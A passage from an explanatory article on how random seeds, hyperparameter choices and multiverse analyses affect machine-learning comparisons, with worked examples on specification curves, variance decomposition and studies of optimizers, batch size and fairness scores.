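| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

DEHB looked better than random search when tuned on one seed but did far worse on new seeds. It tries more configurations for the same computing budget, which may give it more chances to find one that suits a particular seed. Eimer and colleagues recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing every method in a comparison. Reporting a new method's results on its tuning seeds and its baseline's results on test seeds would be unfair, even if both had the same tuning budget.

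Tuning on more seeds didn't reliably improve results on new ones. Random search improved between one seed and three, but DEHB got worse. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Hertel, Baldi and Gillen, 2020) similarly found that, on two control tasks, repeating each configuration didn't help a search find settings that worked better across seeds. With a fixed budget, every repeat uses up a run that could have tested another configuration. Still, tuning on very few seeds can make the final comparison unstable. In simulated studies of reinforcement-learning algorithms, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that conclusions varied more when researchers chose settings on three seeds than on 100.

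The ranking of a whole grid also varies with the seed. Raj and Deb (2026), in *EvE*, trained a small network to predict people's income from census data, using Adam with 48 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings from two training seeds agreed. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and the average was 0.69. Ignoring ties, this means that roughly 15% of the pairs of configurations, or about 170 of 1,128, changed order between the two seeds.

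In a second search, which varied the network's size and the learning rate, tau was 0.67 between two seeds of Adam but 0.85 between Adam and the closely related AdamW, so changing the seed changed the ranking more than changing the optimizer did. In the first search, the two values were nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.71. These figures come from one data set and the first stage of a search, after 100 of an eventual 3,000 budget units, so rankings might agree better after full training. But the search discarded two thirds of the configurations at that stage, so chance partly determined which ones reached full training.

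### Seeds in language models

For language models, the seed can control the random choice of words in an answer, so changing it requires no retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each in this way. One of their tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In a later comparison with ten seeds, a widely used base model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Open-RS1, a further-trained version of that model, averaged 28.9%, although its creators had reported strong gains. DeepScaleR, trained from the same base, scored 37.0% and kept an 8-point lead on the following year's problems.

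Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small and note that many published gains fall within the range of the base model's single runs. Falling within that range is a good reason to distrust a gain based on one run, but the criterion is too strict for averages, because the average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 has a standard error of only 1.5. More runs still use the same 30 questions, so they can't show whether a model is better at mathematics or only at those questions. They also don't remove every other source of variation. One model's score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters even after averaging over seeds.

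Retraining a language model takes much more computation than asking it the same questions again, so studies of training seeds usually have only about three runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training sets to improve a disappointing score. They then retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

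They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. These numbers are rough because they rely on a standard deviation estimated from three runs. Even if scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times it. Two of the three scores were also similar and the third was much lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than a bell curve.

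Yet all three models reasoned in Greek when they were supposed to. The same seeds can be too few for one claim and enough for another:

- *QLPO* (2026) found an accuracy gain of 0.3 points on a 7-billion-weight model, smaller than the spread between seeds. The new method also shortened the answers by 27%, consistently across three seeds.
- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training a 3-billion-weight model on artificial sequences first had an effect in the same direction with all three seeds in every category of practical tasks. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.
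- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) scored a fine-tuned model's harmfulness at anything from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the models more harmful in every case.

The measured variation also depends on which random step the researcher repeats. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used one seed to select training text and another to train the model. For randomly selected web text and a model with 3.33 billion weights, the standard deviation was 0.45 points between selection seeds and 0.09 between training seeds. At 1.34 billion weights, it was 0.26 between selection seeds and 0.41 between training seeds. Each figure comes from three runs, so the change with size may be chance. But at the larger size, a researcher who varied only the training seed would have underestimated the result's variation by a factor of about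 five.

### Dividing twelve runs

Suppose a researcher can afford twelve runs and wants to estimate a method's average score over all reasonable configurations. Configurations differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points, and seeds add a standard deviation of 1 point. If she picks *c* configurations at random and divides *n* runs equally between them, the standard error of her average is

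*√(2²/c + 1²/n)*

If she ran twelve seeds on one configuration, she would calculate a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29 points, from the spread of her results. That is correct for the configuration she chose. But if she used her mean result to estimate the average over configurations, the standard error would be √(4 + 1/12), or 2.02 points, seven times as large.

| Division of the 12 runs | Error for the average over configurations |
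|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 12 seeds | 2.02 points |
| 4 configurations, 3 seeds each | 1.04 points |
| 12 configurations, 1 seed each | 0.65 points |

The total number of runs is the same in every row, so the part of the error due to seeds doesn't change. Only adding configurations reduces the rest. However, the twelve-configuration design can't separate the effect of a configuration from the effect of its seed. Repeating a few of the configurations with new seeds would show how large each effect is. The same formula applies to the gap between two methods run at the same configurations, with the 2 and the 1 now describing how much the gap varies.

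Bouthillier and colleagues derived the general version. Let *σ²* be the variance of a single score when everything varies, and *ρ* the correlation between runs that share one tuned configuration. The variance of an average of *k* such runs is

*σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²*

The first term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, but the second approaches *ρσ²*. In the example, *σ²* is 2² + 1² = 5 and *ρ* is 4/5, so even an unlimited number of seeds leaves an error of 2 points.

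They then measured this limit on their five tasks, counting each repeat of the entire process, including the hyperparameter search, as one full run. When they tuned once and varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were equivalent to no more than about two full runs. When they also varied the data split, example order and other random steps, the 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 full runs, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for 100 full runs, so a researcher who can run only one search should randomise everything else.

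### Uses and limits of more seeds

Running many seeds on one configuration is the right choice when the claim is about that configuration, as when a hospital's vendor retrains the same system every year. More runs also show how often training fails. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels wrong. One seed led to no loss of accuracy, another to an 11% loss, and a third to complete collapse. *Persuasion Index* (2026) trained a language classifier with ten seeds, and on one data set a single run identified no positive examples correctly. If one run in ten fails, a set of three runs will include no failures 73% of the time, while a set of 30 will include none only 4% of the time.

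More seeds also help compare two methods whose settings are already final. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest running methods A and B in pairs and measuring the share of pairs that A wins. They call A better only if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50% and extends past 75%. In simulations based on their tasks, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, while checking whether the difference between two single runs exceeded a typical published gain missed about 75%.

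One run can be enough to measure a property of an existing model if the measurement covers many examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026) allows a single seed when measuring how many of a small model's drafted words a larger model accepts, because the average covers many prompts. It does not allow a single seed for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, because another training run could easily show no gain.

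Running more seeds can't correct a poor choice of settings. In *Many Optimizers But Only One Training Path*, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) gave nine optimizers the same ten seeds, data splits and data order, and calculated paired confidence intervals. On one insurance task, Muon came 15th out of 16 training procedures, although an earlier benchmark of similar data had found it consistently better than AdamW. They list Muon's learning rate, which they had fixed at 0.001 in advance, among the possible reasons, along with their unusually small network. More seeds would give a more precise measure of Muon's performance at 0.001, but testing whether that rate was the problem would require runs at other rates.

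## How sensitivity sweeps and multiverse analyses are built and read

A sensitivity sweep repeats an experiment while varying one or more settings, such as the learning rate of the Muon optimizer, to see how much the result changes. A multiverse analysis covers every reasonable combination of choices, or a planned sample of them. The hard part is usually deciding which combinations to include and how to interpret the spread of results.

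Suppose a researcher wants to know whether method A is more accurate than method B, and can't tell which of three learning rates and two batch sizes other people will use. She trains both methods in all six universes, with enough seeds to make chance negligible, and subtracts B's accuracy from A's. The differences, in percentage points, are:

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate | +2.0 | +1.0 |
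| Middle rate | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| High rate | −1.5 | −2.5 |

A wins in the three universes with the low rate, and B wins in the three with the high rate. The even win count and the average difference of −0.17 points make A and B look tied because neither summary separates the results by rate.

### Choosing the universes

*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, begins with the claim and the quantity used to test it. Here the quantity is A minus B at identical settings, so the analysis is about fixed configurations. If the claim were about tuned methods, the researcher would run a separate search for each method, and the learning rate would be part of that search rather than a decision in the multiverse.

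Next, she lists the decisions and the options for each. Short and colleagues describe three ways to find them: reviewing the literature, consulting experts, or asking independent teams how each would do the analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, accept an analysis if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm is nearly the same as adding 1.1, so only one should count. Learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011 would usually be duplicates too.

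Short and colleagues also distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones, building on work by Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad. An option is defensible if it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two options are equivalent if either could replace the other by some stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. For a language model, accuracy on the first attempt and accuracy within 256 attempts are both defensible, but they measure different abilities. Someone investigating why published results conflict may want every defensible option, while someone testing a single claim should normally keep only equivalent ones.

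The researcher should leave out combinations that are impossible or make no sense, such as a batch too large for the computer's memory, and publish a list of them with her reasons. She should keep runs that diverge, because those combinations were possible and the failure is a result. Dropping them afterwards would favour whichever method fails more often. But a few failed runs can dominate an average, so it is safer to also report the failure rate.

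### One setting at a time or all together

The sweep that needs the least compute starts from one configuration and changes one setting at a time. In the example, a researcher might start at the middle rate with a small batch, where A leads by 0.5 points, then try the other two rates and the other batch size. That makes four universes instead of six. She can predict the remaining two because A does exactly 1 point worse with the large batch at every rate.

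That prediction fails if the settings interact. Suppose the two high-rate results were the other way round, −2.5 with a small batch and −1.5 with a large one. The sweep would still show that the large batch lowers A's result by 1 point at the middle rate, so the researcher would predict −3.5 for the high rate and large batch, when the true value would be −1.5.

A full grid reveals every interaction among the listed options but, as with AdamW's eight settings, it soon becomes too large to run.

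Rewolinski and colleagues constructed an example with twelve yes-or-no decisions, and therefore 4,096 universes, to show how much a small sweep can miss. The twelfth decision lowers accuracy by 30 points when six of the others are all on, and otherwise has no effect. Someone who starts with everything off and changes one decision at a time would conclude that the twelfth is harmless.

Random sampling takes fewer runs than the full multiverse but can miss a rare failure. The failure here occurs in 32 of the 4,096 universes, so a random sample of 100 has about a 55% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 91% chance. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand universes at random when there are too many to run. Random sampling also tries more values of settings that can take any value in a range, such as the learning rate. Nine random runs test nine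 learning rates, while nine runs on a three-by-three grid test only three. However, few pairs of random runs differ in just one setting, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in results.

### Specification curves

Simonsohn and colleagues introduced the specification curve to show all the results along with the choices behind them. A specification is their word for a universe. The upper part of the figure sorts the results from lowest to highest, and the marks below each result show its options. The six universes give this curve:

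| A minus B | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate | | | | | ● | ● |
| Middle rate | | | ● | ● | | |
| High rate | ● | ● | | | | |
| Small batch | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Large batch | ● | | ● | | ● | |

The marks for each learning rate sit together, which means the rate largely determines the result. The marks for batch size alternate, so batch size matters less. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applies the same reading to a much larger curve. There, one statistical setting seemed unrelated to the outcome because the marks for its two values had nearly the same distribution, while decisions about how to model time had a strong influence.

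Large specification curves are hard to read. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, found it barely possible to match results to choices in a curve with 144 specifications, and nearly impossible with 1,728. A density plot, which shows only how often each result occurs, stays readable at any size but leaves out the decisions. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, show both results and decisions in a "multiverse plot", which places a density plot above a heat map of how common each option is at each level of the result. Linde and colleagues object that the heat map gives the most space to the decision with the most options, even if that decision hardly affects the result. They propose drawing a decision tree and cutting it back to the most important branches.

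### The joint test

A curve shows how much the results vary, but not whether they are stronger than chance would produce, so Simonsohn and colleagues added a test of the whole curve. They tried it on a disputed 2014 study by Kiju Jung and three colleagues, which had reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The original analysis left out the two deadliest storms, rated each name's femininity on a scale from 1 to 11 and used one type of regression. Simonsohn and colleagues combined these choices with alternatives they considered equally reasonable and obtained 1,728 specifications.

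The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Feminine names were associated with more deaths in 1,704 specifications (98.6%), but only 37 were statistically significant.

Like minP, the test shuffles one variable, here the storms' names, and reruns every specification on each shuffled data set. It compares a summary of the whole curve, such as the number of significant results, rather than the smallest p-value.

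At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, giving a p-value of 0.85. Nearly all the estimates, 1,704 of them, had the same sign, but this agreement was not significant either (p = 0.156). The specifications use the same storms and overlap heavily, so chance tends to push their estimates in the same direction. Treating the 1,704 results as independent would therefore make the evidence seem overwhelming when it is not.

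The test can also support a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks, and the difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications (p < 0.002). The evidence for a second finding, that these applicants gained less from a better CV, was less clear, with a p-value of 0.030 for the median effect but 0.162 for the number of significant results. The choice of summary is therefore another degree of freedom, which a researcher should settle beforehand.

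A significant joint test rules out only the possibility that chance produced the whole curve. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) presents a newer test for grouped data, such as several measurements of each person. It uses random sign changes instead of shuffling and applies the same changes to every specification to preserve the overlap between specifications. A significant result from this test means that at least one specification has a real effect, a much weaker claim than that the effect holds in general.

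In machine learning, the joint test suits the same cases as minP, in which the models already exist and only the scoring varies.

### Sampling with a surrogate model

When each universe takes hours to train, a researcher can run some of them and predict the results of the others with a surrogate, a fast statistical model of how the result depends on the settings. Bell and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried configuration from the results of similar ones and estimates the variance of each prediction.

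The researcher first chooses a formula, called a kernel, for how similar two configurations are. Suppose that similarity runs from 0 to 1, that she has completed one run, and that random noise in its result has a variance of 0.05. If the variance of a prediction was 1 before that run, then for a configuration with similarity *k* to the tested one it is now

*1 − k² / (1 + 0.05)*

This is 0.23 for a close neighbour with *k* = 0.9, and 0.99 for a distant configuration with *k* = 0.1. The formula doesn't include the completed run's score, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on which configurations were run but not on how well they did.

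Bell and colleagues use this property to choose their runs:

1. Pick a starting set from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the search space more evenly than random draws.
2. Run those configurations and fit the Gaussian process.
3. For each possible next run, calculate how much it would reduce the uncertainty across the whole search space, and choose the runs that would reduce it most.
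4. Refit the model and repeat.

Let *σ²(p)* be the current variance of the prediction at configuration *p*, and *σ²ₓ(p)* the variance after adding a run at *x*. Step 3 then picks the *x* that minimises

*a(x) = ∫ [σ²ₓ(p) − σ²(p)] dp*

At this step, ordinary tuning instead favours configurations that might score highly. Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches by tuning two hyperparameters of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on breast cancer data. Both approaches started from the same sample and tried 23 more configurations. Their best accuracies were similar, but the ordinary search suggested a single small region of good settings, while the exploratory search revealed a long plateau on which one hyperparameter could take any value as long as the other changed with it. Missing the plateau matters little when the goal is only to find a good classifier, but it gives the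 wrong answer about how sensitive the classifier is to its hyperparameters.

To test for interactions, Bell and colleagues fit two versions of the surrogate. In the additive version, each setting has its own separate effect. The other version lets the effect of one setting depend on another. They compare the two with a Bayes factor,

*K = P(data | additive version) / P(data | version with interactions)*

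A Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence against an interaction, and one well below 1 is evidence for it. Sampling continues until the factor is conclusive. This stopping rule suits a question about interactions, but the surrogate might still predict badly in parts of the search space.

A Gaussian process surrogate usually assumes that results change smoothly, so its predictions can be wrong near a learning rate at which training suddenly fails. A simple check is to hold back some completed runs and see how well the surrogate predicts them. The report should distinguish universes that were run from those with only predicted results.

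### Tracing the variation to decisions

Once the results are in, a researcher can calculate how much of their variation comes from each decision. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the same mathematician, Ilya Sobol, as the sequence. Let *Y* be the result, *Xᵢ* the option chosen for decision *i*, and *X₋ᵢ* the options chosen for all the others. The first-order index is

*Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)*

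where *E* is an average and *Var* a variance. In other words, the researcher averages the results for each option, finds the variance of those averages and divides by the variance of all the results.

In the six universes, A's average lead is +1.5 points at the low learning rate, 0 at the middle rate and −2.0 at the high rate. The variance of these three averages is 2.06. A's average lead is +0.33 with small batches and −0.67 with large batches, which gives a variance of 0.25. The variance of all six results is 2.31, so learning rate accounts for 89% of it and batch size for 11%. These shares add up to 100% because learning rate and batch size do not interact in these results.

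The total index also includes interactions:

*Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)*

Here the researcher holds everything else fixed, finds the variance caused by decision *i* alone, and averages it over all the fixed settings. In October 2026, Rewolinski and colleagues generalised this calculation in a framework called DECIDE:

*total(i) = Λ over b of Φ{ f(1, b), f(2, b), …, f(oᵢ, b) }*

The background *b* is one combination of all the other choices, and *f(j, b)* is the result of using option *j* for decision *i* against that background. *oᵢ* is the number of options. *Φ* is any measure of spread and *Λ* any way of summarising the spreads. Reversing the order gives the main effect, which leaves out interactions:

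*main(i) = Φ over j of Λ{ f(j, b) for every b }*

When *Φ* is the variance and *Λ* is the mean, dividing each effect by the variance of all the results gives its Sobol index. In the example, batch size has three backgrounds, one for each learning rate. In each background, the results for the two batch sizes differ by 1 point, so their variance is 0.25. The total effect is the mean of these three variances, which is also 0.25, the same as the main effect.

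Swapping the two results at the high learning rate leaves the total for batch size at 0.25 but lowers its main effect to 0.03, so about nine tenths of its influence comes from its interaction with the learning rate. The total indices for batch size and learning rate both include that interaction, so they add up to about 110%.

DECIDE can measure other effects with different choices of *Φ* and *Λ*. When *Φ* is the range and *Λ* is the maximum, it measures the most that a decision can change the result. In the constructed example with twelve decisions, the decision that can lower accuracy by 30 points ranks last by mean and variance but first by this measure.

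Many researchers instead fit a regression or a random forest to the finished multiverse and use it to estimate how important each decision is. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to part of the data. Rewolinski and colleagues object that such models may fit the multiverse poorly. In their tests, a linear regression explained 82% of the variation in the fertility multiverse but only 49% in the hurricane one. They also built a multiverse of eight universes from three decisions. Switching either of the first two always changes accuracy by 5 points, up or down depending on the other, and switching the third always changes it by 4. The 5-point changes cancel on average, so the regression gave the first two decisions no importance. The random forests also ranked the third decision first.

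In the hurricane data, for example, the choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had the third-largest total effect of seven decisions but almost no main effect, so anyone who looked only at main effects would have dropped it from the analysis.

DECIDE's advantage over a random forest that accounts for interactions was small on real data. Rewolinski and colleagues fixed one decision at a time and checked whether the remaining decisions kept their order of importance. On the hurricane data, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for DECIDE, 0.85 for the forest and 0.69 for regression. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, but with real data there is no correct ranking to compare it with.

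The framework also needs the result of every universe, though its creators suggest estimating it from a planned sample in future. They give rules for common gaps. If one decision fully determines another, researchers should merge the two. If a decision applies only in some universes, as a momentum setting applies only to optimizers that use momentum, researchers should calculate its importance only in those universes and report what share of the multiverse they make up. For large or continuous search spaces, a surrogate is still the practical choice, provided researchers check its fit.

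*Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calculates importances from a coarse grid with two or three values per hyperparameter. Its grid for an image classifier has eight hyperparameters and 384 configurations. The paper uses Shapley effects, which divide each interaction equally among the hyperparameters involved, so the shares add up to 100%. In the altered six-universe example, learning rate would get 94% and batch size 6%.

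Each configuration was trained only once, which makes random variation look like the effect of a decision. If each difference between A and B had a standard error of 0.5 points, the variance that the calculation assigns to batch size would rise on average from its true value of 0.25 to 0.375. Repeating some universes with new seeds lets the researcher estimate this error and subtract its contribution to the variance.

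### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that somebody has to choose the list of options, and that choice can change the results even when both methods stay the same. If the researcher leaves out the high learning rate, A wins in three of four universes, and batch size accounts for 31% of the variance instead of 11%. If she keeps it and adds a fourth rate so close to the low one that it gives the same results, A wins in five of eight universes and the average moves from −0.17 to +0.25.

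Rohrer and colleagues describe one such disagreement. In a 2019 multiverse analysis, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski concluded that teenagers' well-being has only a small association with their use of digital technology. Jean Twenge and her colleagues rejected some of their analytic choices, built their own multiverse from the same surveys, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Rohrer and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep whichever options support their result, or leave out a whole multiverse that doesn't.

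Preregistration is the most direct way to guard against a biased list of options. Short and colleagues advise researchers to register the options, exclusions and planned summaries before seeing results. Simonsohn and colleagues add that it is harder to hide a biased choice in a whole family of analyses than in a single one. Researchers can also let many others propose the options, as the tutorial *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* teaches. A machine-learning researcher can also declare the range of each hyperparameter and limit her claim to those ranges. These methods let readers see which choices they disagree about, but they don't make the list neutral. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that different experts will produce different lists.

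People also tend to misread a share of universes as a probability. Rohrer and colleagues, citing earlier work on how people display multiverses, call this the "illusion of probability". A wins in half of the six universes, but that doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of being the better method, because the researcher picked the universes and some may be much more sensible than others. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) likewise doesn't assume that the specifications are a random sample or that their frequencies are probabilities.

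Short and colleagues recommend treating every result as possible, however rare. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if every universe is justified. They add that authors and readers find the approach unattractive because a single odd universe can prevent a firm conclusion.

Weights can turn a share into a probability, but only for a stated group of users. If 60% of users choose the low rate, 30% the middle and 10% the high, and half of the users at each rate use small batches, A's average lead becomes +0.7 points and a randomly chosen user has a 75% chance of doing better with A. That is not the probability that A is better in general, and calculating it requires data on which settings users actually choose. DECIDE can use such weights, but its neat division into main effects and interactions requires the decisions to be independent, and engineers often raise the learning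 rate and the batch size together.

Universes also share data and most of their settings, so even many agreeing universes, such as the hurricane study's 1,704 specifications, may provide little more evidence than one. A joint test of whether any effect exists accounts for this overlap. For other questions, Short and colleagues suggest measuring and reporting how similar the universes' processed data sets are, so that readers don't mistake near-copies for independent support.

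Rohrer and colleagues object most strongly to pooling results from analyses that answer different questions. In 2025, Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications on questions in political science and concluded that the results were fragile. Katrin Auspurg replied that many of the specifications had no good justification. When she settled on a clear question and removed most of those specifications, the results became more stable. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, warn that inference from a specification curve can produce severe bias and false positives if some analyses adjust for the wrong variables.

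Auspurg recommends a small number of carefully justified models. In machine learning, that would mean separate multiverses for fixed and tuned configurations, or for first-attempt accuracy and accuracy within 256 attempts. Rohrer and colleagues note that splitting a multiverse makes more work for authors and readers, and that researchers often don't know whether two analyses answer the same question. They also see a legitimate use for multiverses that mix questions. A critic who wants to show what other researchers might have reported can include different questions if those researchers could plausibly have switched between them.

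Linde and colleagues draw a related distinction between reading the results alone and reading them together with the choices that produced them. They cite a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses took the first approach. For the six universes, the first approach gives "three out of six". The second gives usable advice, which is to choose A at the low rate, B at the high rate, and either one at the middle rate depending on the batch size.

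Rohrer and colleagues still value the multiverse as a way of thinking about analyses somebody could have done. Unlike a correction for multiple tests, it doesn't require a record of everything the original researchers tried. They compare it to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, which ignores problems such as dropout and measurement error but provides a useful baseline.

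## What multiverse analyses of machine-learning claims have found

Bell and colleagues, who introduced multiverse analysis to machine learning, tried it on three problems. The project took 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775. Other researchers have since applied the method to fairness scores and to the classification of political speech, and safety researchers have run partial versions of it. In most of these studies, one or two choices largely determined the result, and sometimes the multiverse had left those choices out.

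The smallest problem was the support vector machine from the previous section, where ordinary tuning found one small region of good settings and exploration found a long plateau. Bell and colleagues also checked whether settings on the plateau were interchangeable in how they treated different groups. They randomly assigned each tissue sample to a "majority" or a "minority" group and compared the classifier's results for the two. The gap between the groups changed along the plateau, even though overall accuracy stayed high. Because the labels were random, the gap arose by chance in this data set and is not evidence of real discrimination. However, it shows that equally accurate configurations can misclassify different people, and someone who stops at the first good region will not see the alternatives.

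### Adam and SGD at a shared learning rate

For their second problem, Bell and colleagues returned to the dispute over whether Adam performs worse than SGD. They trained VGG16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, at 96 combinations of learning rate (10⁻⁴ to 1) and Adam's *ε* (10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴). For each universe, they calculated SGD's test accuracy minus Adam's.

SGD outperformed Adam across a wide band of learning rates starting at 10⁻³, while Adam did better below and above the band. The paper gives the band's upper edge as 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, which can't be right because the search stopped at 1. The exponent is probably missing a minus sign, since 10^(−1/2), about 0.32, lies inside the range. Adam's advantage is less certain above the band than below it, because the surrogate's predictions had higher variance at the highest learning rates.

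The learning rate accounted for 99% of the variance in the result. The estimate for *ε* was −0.4%, but a share of variance can't be negative, so this amounts to zero with some estimation error. The Bayes factor was 2,635 in favour of the version without an interaction between the two settings. Bell and colleagues concluded that SGD often but not always beats Adam, and that someone with a small tuning budget should tune the learning rate instead of *ε*.

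Each universe gave both optimizers the same learning rate, so this is a comparison at fixed configurations. Suppose SGD reaches its best accuracy, 93%, at a learning rate of 0.1, where Adam gets 85%, and Adam reaches its best, also 93%, at 0.0003, where SGD gets 89%. SGD leads by 8 points at the first rate and trails by 4 at the second. The learning rate explains all of that variation, yet the optimizers tie when each uses its own best rate. The 99% figure therefore measures how much the gap between the optimizers depends on the learning rate they share. Bell and colleagues also suggest that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is appropriate. They may well be right, but differences at shared rates can't establish it.

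The finding about *ε* doesn't necessarily contradict Choi and colleagues or Cooper and colleagues, who both made SGD's advantage disappear by tuning *ε*. This search stopped at 10⁻⁴, far below the huge values at which they made Adam behave like the heavy-ball method, so the two sets of results describe different ranges of *ε*.

### Batch size and the discarded runs

The largest of the three studies examined batch size. Engineers like large batches because many processors can share the work, but several teams had reported that networks trained with them did worse on new data, a problem called the "generalization gap". Other teams had found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size reduced the gap.

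Bell and colleagues varied batch size from 16 to 8,192 and learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 0.32 across three image networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18) and three data sets: CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The researchers report 224 trials, but the six batches of 32 trials they describe total only 192. A starting sample of 32 would explain the difference.

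Nine trials failed to converge, and another 115 didn't reach 99% accuracy on the training data. Bell and colleagues discarded these and fitted their surrogate to the remaining 100. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they found another plateau. Test accuracy stayed roughly level as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and fell when either was too large for the other. The pattern was similar for all three networks. They found no consistent penalty for large batches after accounting for the learning rate, and concluded that the results supported raising batch size and learning rate in proportion.

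The statistical evidence for this interaction is much weaker than in the optimizer study. The Bayes factor was 0.58, so the data were only about 1.7 times as probable under the version with an interaction as under the version without one. Without Tiny ImageNet, the Bayes factor was 0.34, which raises that ratio to about 2.9. Most statisticians wouldn't call either result conclusive. When interactions were included, the learning rate accounted for 19% of the variance and the batch size for 15%, each with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

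Tiny ImageNet also took up much of the sample. Of the 42 models trained on it, 22 passed the 99% cut, but none got more than 1% of the test images right. Bell and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Networks that fit real photographs this well normally recognise far more than 1% of new ones, so the cause could also be a fault in the data or the code, such as mismatched test labels. Excluding those 22 models leaves 78 runs for six pairs of network and data set, or about 13 per pair, each with a single seed. The surrogate compensates by sharing information between pairs, which works if the pairs behave alike.

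The 99% cut is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and it removed more than half of the trials. There is a good argument for excluding half-trained networks, because the generalization gap is about models that have learned their training data and still do badly on new data. But the cut also leaves out a disadvantage of large batches that would matter to an engineer limited to a fixed number of passes. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps with a batch size of 16 and only about six with 8,192, so a large-batch run may fall short of 99% simply because it took too few steps.

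Filtering can also distort the surrogate's predictions. If large batches reach 99% only at high learning rates, no runs with large batches and low rates remain, and the surrogate has to extrapolate to that region. Bell and colleagues name the rule for stopping training as one of the most interesting decisions to add, since earlier work had traced conflicting findings to it. They could also add the filtering cutoff, with options such as 95%, 99% and no cutoff, and check whether the plateau remains.

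### Fairness scores that range from 0 to 1

In *Re-evaluating scientific claims with a multiverse analysis*, a guest lecture on this work, Bell suggested that a future multiverse analysis could examine definitions of fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) kept one definition fixed and varied almost everything else. Their models used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance.

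They measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of insured people whom the model correctly labels as insured, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels as insured. The score is

*max(largest TPR − smallest TPR, largest FPR − smallest FPR)*

where "largest" and "smallest" refer to the groups with the highest and lowest rates. A score of 0 means that the model treats all groups alike by this measure, and 1 is the worst possible score.

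Nine decisions about data and modelling produced 61,440 universes. The decisions included whether to give the model race and sex as inputs, how to group ages and incomes, which of four types of model to train, and how many people to label as uninsured. Fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so a developer could often find a fairer model without losing accuracy.

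The choices of stratification and cutoff mattered far more than the other decisions. Stratification determines whether the training and test sets have the same proportions of insured people, of racial groups, or of both. The cutoff is the predicted score at which the model labels someone as insured.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance in fairness |
|---|---|
| Stratification of the split | 37.5% |
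| Interaction of stratification and cutoff | 31.3% |
| Cutoff | 8.1% |
| Next largest source | 0.8% |

Labelling only the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when the split preserved the proportion of insured people, but the best average fairness with the other three ways of splitting. Researchers who changed one decision at a time could easily have missed this.

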